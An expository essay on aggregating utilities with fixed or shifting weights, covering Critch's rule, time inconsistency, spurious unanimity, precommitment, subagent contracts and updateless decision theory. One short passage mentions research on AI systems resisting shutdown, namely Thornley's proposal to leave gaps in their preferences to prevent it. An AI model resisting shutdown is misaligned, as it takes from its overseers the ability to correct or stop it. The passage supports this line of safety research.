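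The rule also covers machines that make several choices in a row. One works backwards from the last choice, taking the later parts of the plan as given. The probabilities used are those of the observations given the machine's past actions, so nobody gains weight for having predicted what the machine would do.

Critch's proof uses an imaginary coin, weighted by *w*₁ and *w*₂, whose result the machine never sees. The coin determines which party's beliefs about the world are true, and only that party's utility counts. A policy is Pareto optimal for the two parties exactly when it is optimal in this imaginary problem for some choice of weights. The parties' effective weights are proportional to the probabilities the machine should give the two sides of the coin, given what it has observed.

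Critch calls the coin a fiction because it ties a view of how the world works to a view of what is worth pursuing. He also speculates that it might fit some people's moral experience. If someone's outlook is a mixture of such paired views, observing the world would shift their priorities, and this might feel like discovering the answer to a moral question. If an agent has several values but only one set of beliefs, the result implies no such shift, and the weights stay the same.

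Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent of this kind and ran it on a grid representing a frozen lake. One party wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move fails with probability 0.2.

Desai and colleagues tested how such an agent behaves, and it settled the bet as the theory predicts. On a grid where moves always succeed, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. Each success multiplies the first party's relative weight by 1/0.8, so eight multiply it by about six. On a slippery grid, the first move went wrong. The first party had given this a probability of zero, so its weight fell to zero at once and stayed there. The experiment did not test whether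 people would accept such an agent. The losing party's own forecast of its reward dropped sharply in both runs, which might tempt it to withdraw.

### When the parties discount the future differently

A difference in patience shifts the weights in much the same way. Suppose each period of delay multiplies the value of a gain by 0.95 for the first partner and 0.90 for the second. These numbers are their *discount factors*. If the partners plan everything today, the total for period *t* is the first partner's utility times *w*₁ × 0.95^*t* plus the second's times *w*₂ × 0.90^*t*. With equal starting weights, the ratio after ten periods is (0.95/0.90)¹⁰, or about 1.7:1. The more patient partner gains weight because the other cares less about what happens that far ahead.

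In the workshop example, this makes no difference until period 26, when the ratio passes 4:1. From then on, the plan gives the first partner the workshop in B as well as in A.

But if the partners planned afresh in period 26 with equal weights, they would go back to giving the second partner the day in B, so they would no longer choose the plan they made at the start. Economists call this *time inconsistency*. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) found that when people share one stream of consumption and their time preferences differ at all, every Pareto efficient way of combining their utilities is time-inconsistent unless it makes one person a dictator.

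Adding up the utilities also makes the group biased towards the present. Suppose two people with the discount factors above get the same utility from a shared good. Together they value a unit one period from now at 0.925 of a unit today, the average of 0.95 and 0.90. But they value a unit in period 11 at about 0.932 of a unit in period 10, because by then the patient person accounts for more of the total. Today, they would therefore plan to wait from period 10 to period 11 to get 7.5% more. When period 10 arrives and they restart discounting from that period, they won't wait.

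Jackson and Yariv ran laboratory experiments in which people chose on behalf of others. Three quarters of these "social planners" showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. Their earlier abstract, *Collective Time Preferences*, applied the theoretical result to single decision-makers who contain several "personalities". An agent whose values have different discount factors has this problem even if it has no one else to bargain with.

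Millner and Heal, in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, replied that the result depends on a further assumption. A related paper with the same main title, *Collective intertemporal choice*, separates two properties. *Time consistency* requires a plan that is optimal at one date to stay optimal at all later dates. *Time invariance* requires preferences to stay the same when the whole calendar moves forward or back. A single person who discounts at a constant rate has both, but a group with different rates has to choose between them. Millner and Heal point out that the group can be time-consistent by giving up time invariance.

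The workshop plan does this if the partners keep counting periods from the day they made it. In period 26 they use a ratio of about 4.1:1, as planned, and have no reason to revise. If they restart the count each morning, their choices stay time-invariant but no longer follow the plan. Jackson and Yariv's theorem therefore shows only that a group has to remember when it started in order to follow fixed weights through time. The experiments suggest that people who choose for a group rarely do this unprompted.

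### In what sense shifting weights are fixed in advance

A machine that follows Critch's rule doesn't use fixed weights in the strict sense, because it doesn't maximise the same sum in every situation. But the parties choose the starting weights on the first day, and their probabilities and discount factors then determine the weights for every history and date. They could give the machine a table of all these weights at the start. This answers kilobug's complaint that someone who can pick new coefficients each time can justify almost anything, since nobody picks coefficients after the start.

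Critch's rule also changes the weights for a different reason than a bargaining rule does. Alice and Bob's robot has the same options whether the cake is red or green, so the Nash rule applied on the day would give the same result for either colour. Under Critch's rule, the weights are 9:1 for a red cake and 1:9 for a green one. Critch's result therefore rules out one constant ratio for people who disagree, but they should still choose a policy as a single decision.

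### Agreement for conflicting reasons

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin thought that agreements of this kind deserve much less respect. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) describes an imaginary poor country that must decide whether to build a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to sweep away the country's old way of life. The rest expect the old way of life to survive, with a little more convenience, and want the bridge for that reason. Everyone is in favour, but each group's reason contradicts the other's. Mongin called this *spurious unanimity* and argued that it gives an outside observer, such as the organisation paying for the bridge, no reason to build it.

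The cake bet has the same structure, and a version of the workshop example shows how bad the result can be. Suppose each partner expects the materials to suit the other, so the first gives A a probability of 0.1 and the second gives it 0.9. With equal starting weights, the effective weights in A are 1:9, so giving the day to the first partner scores 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 and giving it to the second scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The same happens in B with the roles exchanged, so the plan always gives the workshop to the partner whom the materials don't suit.

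| Plan | What each partner expects, by their own beliefs | What each would get on average if A and B were equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Day goes to the partner whom the materials don't suit | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Nash rule in each situation | 0.65 | 1.25 |
| Day goes to the partner whom the materials suit | 0.4 | 2 |

Both partners prefer the first plan, and by their own beliefs it is Pareto optimal. Yet for any single probability of A strictly between 0 and 1, some other plan would give both of them more, whichever partner is right about the materials. The theorem's guarantee that no other plan is better for everyone is worth much less here than when the partners share a prior.

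Mongin's objection accompanies a theorem of his, which Mongin and Pivato explain for two people. Suppose the two people and an observer all obey Savage's axioms, and the observer respects the two people's unanimous preferences (the Pareto principle). If the two have different utility functions and agree about at least one pair of prospects, they must also have the same probabilities. With two possible states, a weighted sum of their expected utilities has four terms, one for each person in each state. The observer's expected utility has only two, each one probability times one utility. The two sums can match for every prospect only if the four terms share a common factor, which they don't when the two people differ in both beliefs and utilities. So although people who disagree can have a Pareto optimal policy, they can't in general hand the choice to an observer who has one set of beliefs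 and one utility function and always respects their agreements.

Mongin and Pivato describe three ways out: judging welfare only ex ante, judging it only ex post, or finding a compromise. Critch's rule takes the first. In his own paper, Mongin considers a compromise in which unanimous preferences bind the observer only when people agree about both the probabilities and the utilities behind them. This avoids the impossibility. In the workshop, an observer who averaged the partners' probabilities would give A a probability of 0.5 and, with equal weights, give the day to whoever could use it. But each partner would expect only 0.4 from that plan, less than from bargaining, and the observer would have to impose it on both.

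One reply to Mongin is that the partners aren't asking an observer for approval. Critch and Russell compare a Pareto optimal policy to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The bettors have incompatible reasons for making the bet, but few would say that this makes it void. Mongin leaves room for this reply because he separates the Pareto principle from the democratic idea that a decision is legitimate when the people concerned have made it. He thought that spurious unanimity probably raises a problem for the democratic idea too, but not one serious enough to call it into question. The partners' consent can therefore give them a reason to carry out the plan even if their agreement is no evidence that the plan is good. Consent gives less support to a planner who chooses weights for people who never agreed to anything, and Mongin's objection seems to me decisive in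 that case.

 Even planners of that kind might still rely on unanimity where it rests on shared reasons.

The other reply concerns Critch's assumption that the parties' beliefs are common knowledge, so that each has already taken the other's opinion into account and still disagrees. Without this assumption, the bet may reflect only missing information. If Alice knows that Bob has seen something she hasn't, she should treat his confidence as evidence, and Critch suggests that she might give up some weight in exchange for what he knows. Parties may also have an incentive to misstate their beliefs, which his result doesn't address.

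Mongin uses an urn to show how much private information matters, even when people agree about the probabilities. The urn holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, put it back and keep the result to themselves. Both then say that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Someone would say this only after drawing a white ball, since the other ball is probably black. An observer who hears both answers can infer that both balls were white, so the total is even. If the two people hear each other's answers, they work this out too and change their minds.

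Mongin connects the example to a theorem by Robert Aumann. If two people start with the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. Alice and Bob can therefore meet Critch's assumption and still bet on the cake only if they started with different priors. In that case, they might still disagree until they see the cake, even if they shared all their evidence about it.

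## Whether the plan will be kept, and when keeping it matters

If the cake turns out to be green, Alice loses her bet and would rather have the robot split the cake, as it would have done without the bet. The workshop partners can also be tempted to abandon their plan, even when they agree about every probability. Under the plan that yields (2, 2), the second partner gets nothing when A arises, while a new bargain under the Nash rule would give that partner 0.5. Nisan's case for fixing the weights assumed that the agent can precommit, and this assumption matters much more for some agents than for others.

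### What precommitment adds

Suppose one person runs the workshop, cares about both trades and weights them equally. When A arises, they compare a total of 4 with a total of 1 and pick (4, 0), as planned. They would do the same if they had forgotten the plan, because a policy that maximises the weighted sum overall also maximises it in each situation. An agent that plans with a single prior and always maximises the same weighted sum therefore carries out its plan unaided.

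The exception is a tie, as under the plan that yields (1, 2.25), because the agent then has to remember which of the tied options it meant to take. Remembering is enough, since no other option scores higher.

An agent that applies the Nash rule afresh, however, can keep its plan only by overriding the rule, because when A arises the rule gives (2, 0.5) and the plan requires (4, 0). If it can't override the rule, it will get (1.25, 1.25) whatever it planned.

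Such an agent could try to settle its later acts one by one, or it could settle the rule that produces them. In a comment on *A fungibility theorem*, Nisan recommended settling the rule, advising an agent with a prior to "adopt a utility function and precommit to maximizing it from now on". An agent that has fully adopted the weights has little left to precommit to. But if its values can still lead it to reconsider the weights, it has an occasion to do so whenever a menu serves one of those values poorly.

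For two people, precommitment only has to stop either from cancelling the plan alone. The option (4, 0) is Pareto optimal in A, so the partners will never both want to replace it. The second partner can get 0.5 only by returning both of them to a state of no agreement, for example by refusing to unlock the door. If the plan stands unless both agree to change it, (4, 0) becomes the disagreement point in A. The Nash rule then picks (4, 0) too, because every other option leaves the first partner worse off than disagreement. The partners can therefore keep using a bargaining rule.

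### Positions on later temptation

Economists first studied the problem in a single person whose weights shift with time. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered someone who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over the future and discounts each pleasure by its distance from the present. Suppose a pleasure counts fully today, half as much tomorrow and 0.4 times as much the day after. On Monday, this person would rather have 15 units on Wednesday (worth 6) than 10 on Tuesday (worth 5). On Tuesday, the 10 units are worth 10 and the 15 are worth 7.5, so the person takes the 10 units.

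Strotz showed that people who keep reconsidering their plan will generally follow it only if they discount the future at a constant rate, so that the relative weight of any two dates never changes. He called this the "harmony case". It is the fixed-weight rule applied to dates instead of values.

Everyone else has two strategies, according to Strotz. They can bind themselves, by removing later options or by arranging a penalty for using them. Strotz, for example, took his own salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, even though this meant giving up interest he could have used. Or they can practise what he called consistent planning, choosing the best plan among those they will actually follow.

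If the workshop partners can't stop themselves from bargaining afresh, consistent planning gains them nothing, because bargaining afresh is the only plan they will follow. Binding themselves to a plan in advance would secure the whole gain. Strotz thought this was only occasionally feasible, because people are unsure about their future tastes and opportunities and will give something up to keep their options open.

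Binding also raises the question of why the earlier judgment should prevail. Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls an estate and dies within the year, leaving control to the next. It isn't obvious that the present eldest should be allowed to tie up the estate for good. The partners can justify binding better than the eldest brother can, because each preferred the plan for their own sake before knowing whom it would favour.

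Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, objected that Strotz and others had discussed precommitment without dealing directly with self-control. The complaint seems fair, because people sometimes keep a resolution when nothing prevents them from breaking it, and neither of Strotz's strategies explains how.

The philosopher Edward McClennen allowed for such cases in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A *resolute* chooser picks the best plan and carries it out because it is the plan, without any device to enforce it. Resolute partners would bargain once, over whole policies, and the second partner would stand aside when A arose. McClennen argued that people who can do this are better off by their own standards than people who have to plan around their later choices.

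The main objection is that when the time comes to keep the plan, doing so may go against what a partner then prefers. If the partners will never meet again, then once A has arisen, the second partner can no longer benefit from what the plan promised in B. If this partner prefers 0.5 to nothing, keeping the plan means acting against that preference. If they now care more about keeping their word than about the 0.5, they have acquired another value, which explains what they do without a special theory of resolve.

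Commenters on *Why Not Subagents?*, a 2023 post by Wentworth and Lorell, report that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson makes a similar point. We can illustrate it with Nisan's child, whose preferences among being a mermaid, an astronaut and a dinosaur run in a circle. Someone who charges a small fee for each swap can lead the child through the circle until it is a mermaid again, with less money. A resolute child can plan to stop before completing the circle, but to keep the plan it must refuse a swap that it strictly prefers to make.

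Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who took part in the same discussion, replied that resolve needn't always be so demanding. When an agent has no preference between two options, its earlier plan only has to determine which one it takes. A fixed-weight agent facing a tie is in much the same position. The second partner, who strictly prefers 0.5 to nothing, needs the more demanding kind of resolve.

The economist Peter Hammond asked what an agent must be like to never need resolve or binding to keep its plans. In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), he represented decisions as trees whose branches are the agent's choices and chance events. He required the agent to judge acts only by their consequences and to choose at each point as if the rest of the tree were the whole problem. An agent that meets both requirements in every tree, and whose preferences satisfy a continuity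 condition, must maximise expected utility.

Suppose the agent prefers *X* to *Y*, and a coin toss will give it either a choice between them or a fixed prize *Z*. If it gets the choice, the rest of the tree contains only *X* and *Y*, so it picks *X*. To be consistent, before the toss it must prefer an even chance of *X* and *Z* to an even chance of *Y* and *Z*. Economists call this condition *independence*. It is the part of expected utility theory that prevents an agent from strictly preferring a coin toss to both of its results. Myerson's linearity is a similar condition that applies to a group.

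Critics argue that a choice can also depend on what happened earlier in the tree. In 1989 the economist Mark Machina described a mother who has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a coin than simply give the treat to either child. After the toss, the rest of the tree contains the same two options as before. If she considered only the rest of the tree, as Hammond requires, she would want to toss again, and then again. A sensible mother hands over the treat, because a fair toss has already taken place.

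Hammond's defenders can count the fair toss as part of the consequence, so that "won the toss" differs from "was simply given the treat". The mother's choice then satisfies Hammond's condition. But if anything in the past can become part of a consequence, almost any behaviour will satisfy it. The partners' problem is simpler, because the definition of a value already excludes a preference for the toss itself. If they use fixed weights, they satisfy the condition without any such addition.

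### When a partner can walk out

Real partners usually have some, but not unlimited, power to bind each other. Economists call this *limited commitment*. They look for the best plan under which nobody, in any situation, gets less than they could get by leaving.

Let *s* be what the losing partner could secure. In A, the plan must give the second partner at least *s*, and each unit given to the second partner costs the first 4 units. The best plan that treats the partners alike is therefore (4 − 4*s*, *s*) in A and (*s*, 4 − 4*s*) in B. Each partner expects

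½(4 − 4*s*) + ½*s* = 2 − 1.5*s*.

| What the losing partner can secure | In A | In B | Each partner expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | 2 |
| 0.2 | (3.2, 0.2) | (0.2, 3.2) | 1.7 |
| 0.35 | (2.6, 0.35) | (0.35, 2.6) | 1.475 |
| 0.5 | (2, 0.5) | (0.5, 2) | 1.25 |

If the partners can reopen the bargain without penalty, the losing partner can secure 0.5, and the whole gain from commitment disappears. Now suppose each partner leaves a deposit with a friend and forfeits it by breaking the agreement. A deposit worth 0.3 reduces what the losing partner can secure to 0.2, so each partner now expects 1.7. Every further 0.1 of deposit adds 0.15 to what each expects, until the deposit reaches 0.5 and they can follow the original plan in full. The partners can therefore keep the original plan without an unbreakable commitment, as long as the penalty is at least what the losing partner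 would gain by reopening the bargain. With a smaller deposit, neither partner forfeits it as long as the plan gives the losing partner at least what they could secure by leaving, after the penalty.

*Recursive Contracts* (Marcet and Marimon, 2019) gives a general method for finding the best plan when people's willingness to take part depends on what they expect later. Each constraint has a *multiplier*, the amount by which the weighted total would rise if the constraint loosened by one unit. The method turns past multipliers into weights for the remaining decisions, so the weights shift as the plan proceeds.

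In an earlier draft, Marcet and Marimon (2009) apply the method to people who share their risks and invest in a project that none of them could undertake alone. Anyone can leave and live on their own income from then on. Whenever the plan would otherwise give someone less than they could get by leaving, the method adds the multiplier to that person's weight. The increase lasts, so the extra amount that persuades them to stay is spread over the current period and many later ones. If the punishment for leaving is so severe that nobody is ever tempted to go, the weights never change.

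Suppose the workshop partners start with equal weights and A arises. If the second partner could be satisfied with one unit less, the first would gain 4 and the second would lose 1, so the total would rise by 3. The multiplier is therefore 3, which raises the second partner's weight from 1 to 4. The ratio of the weights is then 1:4, the only ratio that can support a division of the day in A.

A planner can also use updated weights instead of keeping track of past promises. Recalculating halfway through with the original weights will generally drop the concessions that kept people from leaving. Marcet and Marimon show that a planner who uses the updated weights instead will continue the original plan, at least when each step has a unique solution.

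The workshop doesn't meet that condition. At 1:4, all the options on A's frontier tie, so the weights permit (4, 0) as well as the promised (3.2, 0.2). Marimon and Werner (2021), in *The envelope theorem, Euler and Bellman equations, without differentiability*, show that in such cases the method can produce broken promises and results that aren't optimal. Their remedy is to carry forward information about what each person has been promised, along with the weights. Cole and Kubler (2011), in *Recursive Contracts, Lotteries and Weakly Concave Pareto Sets*, studied the same difficulty earlier, where lotteries flatten the frontier. Ties matter more here because an agent that breaks one wrongly gives someone a reason to leave.

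In a single day's decision, the partners can avoid changing the weights by removing from A's menu every option that would make the second partner leave. The remaining frontier runs from (3.2, 0.2) to (0, 1), and (3.2, 0.2) is the unique best option under equal weights. But this method fails if the partners' willingness to stay today depends on what the plan gives them tomorrow, because they then can't tell which of today's options are acceptable without considering the rest of the plan.

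The prospect of future dealings can replace a deposit. Suppose the partners use the workshop every day, A and B are always equally likely, and any breach makes them bargain afresh from then on. By breaking the plan in A, the second partner gains 0.5 today and loses an expected 0.75 on every later day. If each day counts δ times as much as the one before, the expected loss is worth 0.75δ/(1 − δ) today. This is at least as large as the gain when δ is 0.4 or more, so the partners then need no deposit.

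This depends on the prior. If A has a probability of 0.9, the second partner expects more from bargaining than from equal weights, so their expected future payoff is another reason to leave, however patient they are.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains willpower in a similar way. On his account, a person's successive selves bargain with one another, and each treats its own choice as evidence about what later selves will do. A lapse today therefore also puts later resolutions at risk, which could explain how people resist temptation without binding themselves. They don't always succeed, and Shefrin (2025) describes people who plan which risks they will accept tomorrow and then change their minds as events unfold.

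### Contracts among subagents

If keeping one plan is better for every party, the parties have a reason to make it binding. Wentworth and Lorell use this to argue that a group of agents will tend to turn itself into a single utility maximiser. Wentworth had earlier argued that a group could lack a common utility function without losing anything. He changed his mind because that argument left out contracts.

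In their example, John and David share a pizza. Both like sausage best and plain cheese least. In between, John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. They receive a few random offers to swap their pizza for another, and either can veto a swap.

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Before any offers arrive, they can sign a contract in which each gives up his veto. John will then sometimes have to accept anchovy, and David will sometimes have to give it up.

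This could turn out badly for one of them if one kind of offer is much more common than the other. Wentworth and Lorell therefore let a random draw at the signing determine whether each person gives up the veto. By adjusting the two probabilities, John and David can keep the overall chance of anchovy unchanged. The only net effect is to replace some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, which both prefer.

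The workshop plan works on the same principle and has the same weakness. When someone offers anchovy for mushroom, John would like his veto back. The argument gives John and David a reason to sign a binding contract, but it doesn't show that they can make one.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge other gaps in the argument. John and David ignore future offers when they decide on a swap, yet they sign the contract for the sake of the future. News about which offers are likely can change how valuable a mushroom pizza is for later swaps, so they may need to commit to a policy rather than a fixed ranking of pizzas. The argument also assumes that John and David agree about which offers to expect.

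Thornley replied that an agent can avoid the loss without completing its preferences. It can follow what he calls the *Caprice Rule*, which rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by each of the agent's utility functions and better by at least one. The agent chooses freely among the rest. An agent that looks ahead and follows this rule won't keep a mushroom pizza when it could have traded its way to pepperoni. An agent that doesn't look ahead will miss the chance, but it won't know what it missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change. In Thornley's view, the pressure to complete the agent's preferences comes only from a designer who looks ahead on its behalf.

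Thornley had a practical interest in the answer. He hopes that designers can leave certain gaps in AI systems' preferences so that the systems don't resist being shut down. If agents tend to fill such gaps by themselves, the proposal may not work.

Wentworth objected that the Caprice Rule requires the agent to know in advance which trades will be available. Thornley answered that the agent needs only probabilities. If it thinks it has an even chance of a later offer, it can treat its first trade as a lottery over where it would end up. He gave the example of someone who weighs love against money but has no exact exchange rate. The weight on love can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on money. A career that scores 10 for money and 0 for love is neither better nor worse than one with the scores reversed, because which career ranks higher depends on the weight. This is still true if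 the money score is raised to 11.

Another commenter thought that the Caprice Rule amounts to choosing the best plan and sticking to it, so that any single run of choices could also have come from a utility maximiser. Thornley disagreed, because the agent's preferences over the same options can still have gaps that no utility function allows. The fungibility theorem partly supports both views. If the agent can randomise and rejects every plan that some other plan beats in this way, the plan it adopts maximises a weighted sum, with a weight on love somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. That weight is fixed within the plan, but the agent may use a different one for its next plan. The implications of the Caprice Rule therefore depend, like those of bargaining, on how much the agent plans at once.

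Other replies concerned the contracts themselves. One commenter imagined John and David on a desert island, where a rescue boat can take only one of them, and expected them to fight rather than make a contract. Even if they agreed to draw lots, a deposit or the loss of future cooperation would do little to deter the loser from breaking the agreement. Another commenter noted that contracts can be expensive to make, and that people with private information about what a trade is worth to them can't always reach an efficient deal.

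### When the payoff depends on the plan

In the cases so far, the agent's choice in one situation has not affected what it gets in another. When it does, an agent with a single fixed utility function can still fail to carry out its best plan.

Suppose a town would gain 10 from a new factory. Once the factory stands, the town could gain another 5 by taxing it, but the owner won't build if they expect the tax. If the town promises not to tax, and keeps its promises, it gets 10. If it instead waits to decide until the factory is built, it would impose the tax, because 15 is more than 10, even though its values haven't changed. The owner foresees this and doesn't build, so the town gets nothing.

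Marcet and Marimon's method also covers government policies of this kind. The promise enters the later decision as an extra weight, and a government that resets this weight to zero when it reconsiders will break the promise. The town's ordinary utility function has no such weight.

In the philosophical version of the problem, you don't even have the chance to make a promise. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, a 2009 LessWrong post, Vladimir Nesov imagined a highly reliable predictor that tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. You learn all this after the coin has landed tails.

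Let *p* be the probability with which your policy has you pay on tails. If the predictor is always right and its payment is proportional to *p*, the policy's expected yield in dollars is

½ × 10,000*p* − ½ × 100*p* = 4,950*p*.

The best policy is therefore to pay, which earns an expected $4,950. But if you decide only after learning that the coin landed tails, you compare losing $100 with losing nothing, and you refuse.

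The agent values only money, so the conflict doesn't come from the weights. It arises because what the agent gets on heads depends on what it would do on tails, so it can't choose for each situation separately. It has to choose by policy, which means working out on tails which policy would have been best and then following it.

An agent that chooses in this way also needs its prior at the moment of action, even when no options tie. In Nesov's example, if *h* is the prior probability of heads, paying is the best policy only when 10,000*h* is more than 100(1 − *h*), or when *h* is above 1/101. An agent that has seen tails and forgotten the original odds can't tell whether to pay.

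Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed a general theory of this kind, now called *updateless decision theory*. An updateless agent picks the policy that is best according to its prior, then does whatever that policy prescribes for the observations it has made. It doesn't rank the policies again after learning that the coin landed tails, so it pays even though it never made a promise or a plan.

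Updateless choice goes further than resolute choice, as Thornley pointed out in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* A resolute agent sticks to the plan it made, though it can revise its beliefs along the way. An updateless agent acts on the plan it would have made earlier, even if it never made one. The difference matters for partners who first think of fixed weights after reading their supplier's letter. Resolute partners would have no earlier plan to keep, but updateless partners who judge by yesterday's beliefs would still adopt equal weights.

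An updateless agent needs fixed weights less than other agents do. Partners who choose by policy would keep to the plan, so they could bargain once over whole policies and carry out the result without working out any weights.

Many decision theorists think that the updateless agent makes a mistake when it pays, because it knows that the coin landed tails and that it will get nothing in return. Allan Gibbard and William Harper's reply to a related puzzle, in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), also applies here. They argued that if a good predictor rewards people for being irrational, irrational people will do well, but that doesn't make them rational. On this view, it can be rational to turn yourself into someone who would pay before the coin is tossed, and still irrational to pay afterwards.

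Defenders answer that followers of such a theory should, by its own standards, abandon it whenever they foresee a problem like this. This is a real drawback, but it shows only that a theory of rational acts may differ from a theory of which habits to acquire, and the critics already accept that difference.

Another objection is that the figure of $4,950 depends on a prior that gives the agent good reason, before it learns anything, to expect Nesov's predictor and not its opposite. We can just as easily imagine a predictor that gives $10,000 to people who would refuse to pay. If both are equally likely and set the same terms, the rewards cancel out, and refusing saves $100 whenever someone asks for the money.

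The agent must also decide how far back its prior should go. Going back to just before the toss gives the answer above. If the agent goes back far enough, it no longer knows what it owns, whom it will meet or even what it will value, and it may have to honour bargains that benefit agents that never existed. Defenders of the updateless view need a reason to choose one stopping point over another, and the choice can change what the agent should do. The workshop partners can avoid this question if they actually make their plan before they know which situation has arisen, because they then have a definite set of beliefs and an agreement to keep.

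## Whether gains in one situation can pay for losses in another

A second partner who keeps to the plan in A gets nothing, and never receives the 4 units they would have had in B. In the case for fixed weights, those 4 units still count as compensation. Its premise is that a policy is better if it raises the expected amount of every value, and an expected amount adds up gains and losses from situations that can't both happen.

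The premise follows almost directly from the definition of a value. Suppose policy *q* has larger expected amounts of both values than policy *p*, and policy *r* has *q*'s amount of value 1 and *p*'s amount of value 2. The agent prefers *r* to *p* because they differ only in value 1, and *q* to *r* because they differ only in value 2. If the agent's preferences are transitive, it therefore prefers *q* to *p*. So anyone who rejects the premise probably has to say that the things they care about aren't values in the required sense.

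### Goods that are useful only together

The commenter who raised the case of food and water on *A fungibility theorem* gave a formula for it. With *v*₁ units of food and *v*₂ units of water, a person survives for

0.001*v*₁ + 0.001*v*₂ + min(*v*₁, *v*₂)

days. If chance decides which resource the offer of 1,000 units brings, someone who takes it has an expected 500 units of each, against 100 of each from the other offer. They still die after a day.

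The reply that food and water are only means to survival doesn't explain how to tell a value from a means, and the participants took a while to work that out. One of them first suspected ordinary risk aversion, which is easy to deal with. If extra food matters less the more you have, so that its benefit rises with the logarithm of the amount, you can count the logarithm as the value instead. But with no water, days survived rise in a straight line with food, so there is no risk aversion to remove.

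Another commenter changed the formula to *v*₁ × *v*₂ days. With water fixed at 3 units, each unit of food now adds three days, and the person does want as much expected food as possible. Food still isn't a value, because the definition has to hold when the water is uncertain and only its expected amount is fixed. Compare two gambles on a fair coin:

- Heads brings 10 units of food and 10 of water, and tails brings nothing. The expected amounts are (5, 5), and the person survives for 50 days on average.
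- Heads brings 12 units of food, and tails brings 10 units of water. The expected amounts are (6, 5), and the person doesn't survive at all.

The expected amount of water is the same and the expected amount of food is larger, yet the person is worse off.

This suggests how an agent could tell its values from its means. It can keep the odds of each amount of food and each amount of water the same, and change only which amounts occur together. If it cares about the change, food and water don't both count as values, and rescaling each separately won't change that.

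Many ordinary lists would fail. One commenter imagined wanting both your own happiness, *x*, and everyone else's, *y*, with either much less valuable alone. Another participant suggested replacing *x* and *y* with min(*x*, 10*y*) and min(*y*, 10*x*), which makes (2, 2) better than (10, 0) or (0, 10). The first commenter then added a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10). Its expected amounts of *x* and *y* are (5, 5), so it beats (2, 2) on the original list. Both replacement quantities are zero however the coin lands, so (2, 2) beats the coin toss on the new list. Whether an option is Pareto optimal can therefore depend on how the agent writes its list.

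In other cases rescaling the values is enough. Nisan had suggested that someone who cares only about total and average welfare will find it hard to avoid Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. If total welfare has any positive weight, a large enough population will outweigh any average. A commenter proposed adding the arctangents of the two quantities instead. The arctangent of the total can't exceed about 1.57 however many people there are, so adding people can't by itself make up for miserable lives. Maximizing this sum sometimes means choosing a policy with lower expected total and average welfare than an alternative. But it is still a weighted sum of the two arctangents, with fixed weights.

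If the objection holds for someone's list, the theorem doesn't apply to that list, though it does apply to whatever the items are a means to. The person in the desert has only one value, days survived, so there are no weights to choose. The greater danger is that the theorem becomes trivial, because an agent that can find its values only by first working out how everything it cares about combines already has a utility function and doesn't need a reason to adopt one.

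### Fairness and the coin toss

How two people's gains are correlated can also matter, and the objection here is usually about fairness. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, raised it against Harsanyi. A government has one indivisible good and two people with equal claims to it. It can give the good to the first person, which yields (1, 0), or toss a coin between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Many people think the toss is better because it gives both a chance. No weighted sum can rank the toss above both (1, 0) and (0, 1), for the same reason that Peitler's arbitrator can't strictly prefer the coin flip.

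Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, worked out a theory for people who side with Diamond. Individuals still maximise expected utility, and society still prefers any change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off ex ante. But society no longer has to satisfy independence. Two weaker conditions take its place:

- **Mixture symmetry.** If society is indifferent between two options, it doesn't matter which of them has the one-third chance and which the two-thirds chance in a lottery, and likewise for other odds.
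- **Randomisation preference.** If society is indifferent between two options but two people disagree about which is better, an even toss is strictly better than either option.

Together with a continuity condition, these hold exactly when a quadratic function of people's expected utilities represents society's ranking. The function must increase with each person's utility and favour mixtures. For two people whom society treats alike, one example is

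*W* = λ(*u*₁² + *u*₂²) + 2*u*₁*u*₂,

where λ is at least 0 and less than 1. Giving the good to one person scores λ, and tossing a coin, which yields (½, ½), scores (1 + λ)/2. If λ is 0.5, the scores are 0.5 and 0.75. With λ at 0 the formula is twice the Nash product, and as λ approaches 1 it comes to rank options as their plain sum does.

A quadratic function meets the two conditions because it traces a parabola along the straight line between two options. If the two ends are equally high, the parabola is symmetric about the midpoint, which represents an even toss between the options. If it also bends downwards, it peaks at that midpoint.

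This is less of a problem for fixed weights than it seems. *W* increases with everyone's expected utility, so the best policy is Pareto optimal ex ante, and the fungibility theorem gives weights for it. In Diamond's example the weights are equal, all lotteries over the two options tie, and fairness breaks the tie. Epstein and Segal reject Harsanyi's assumption about society's preferences but keep the premise about expected amounts.

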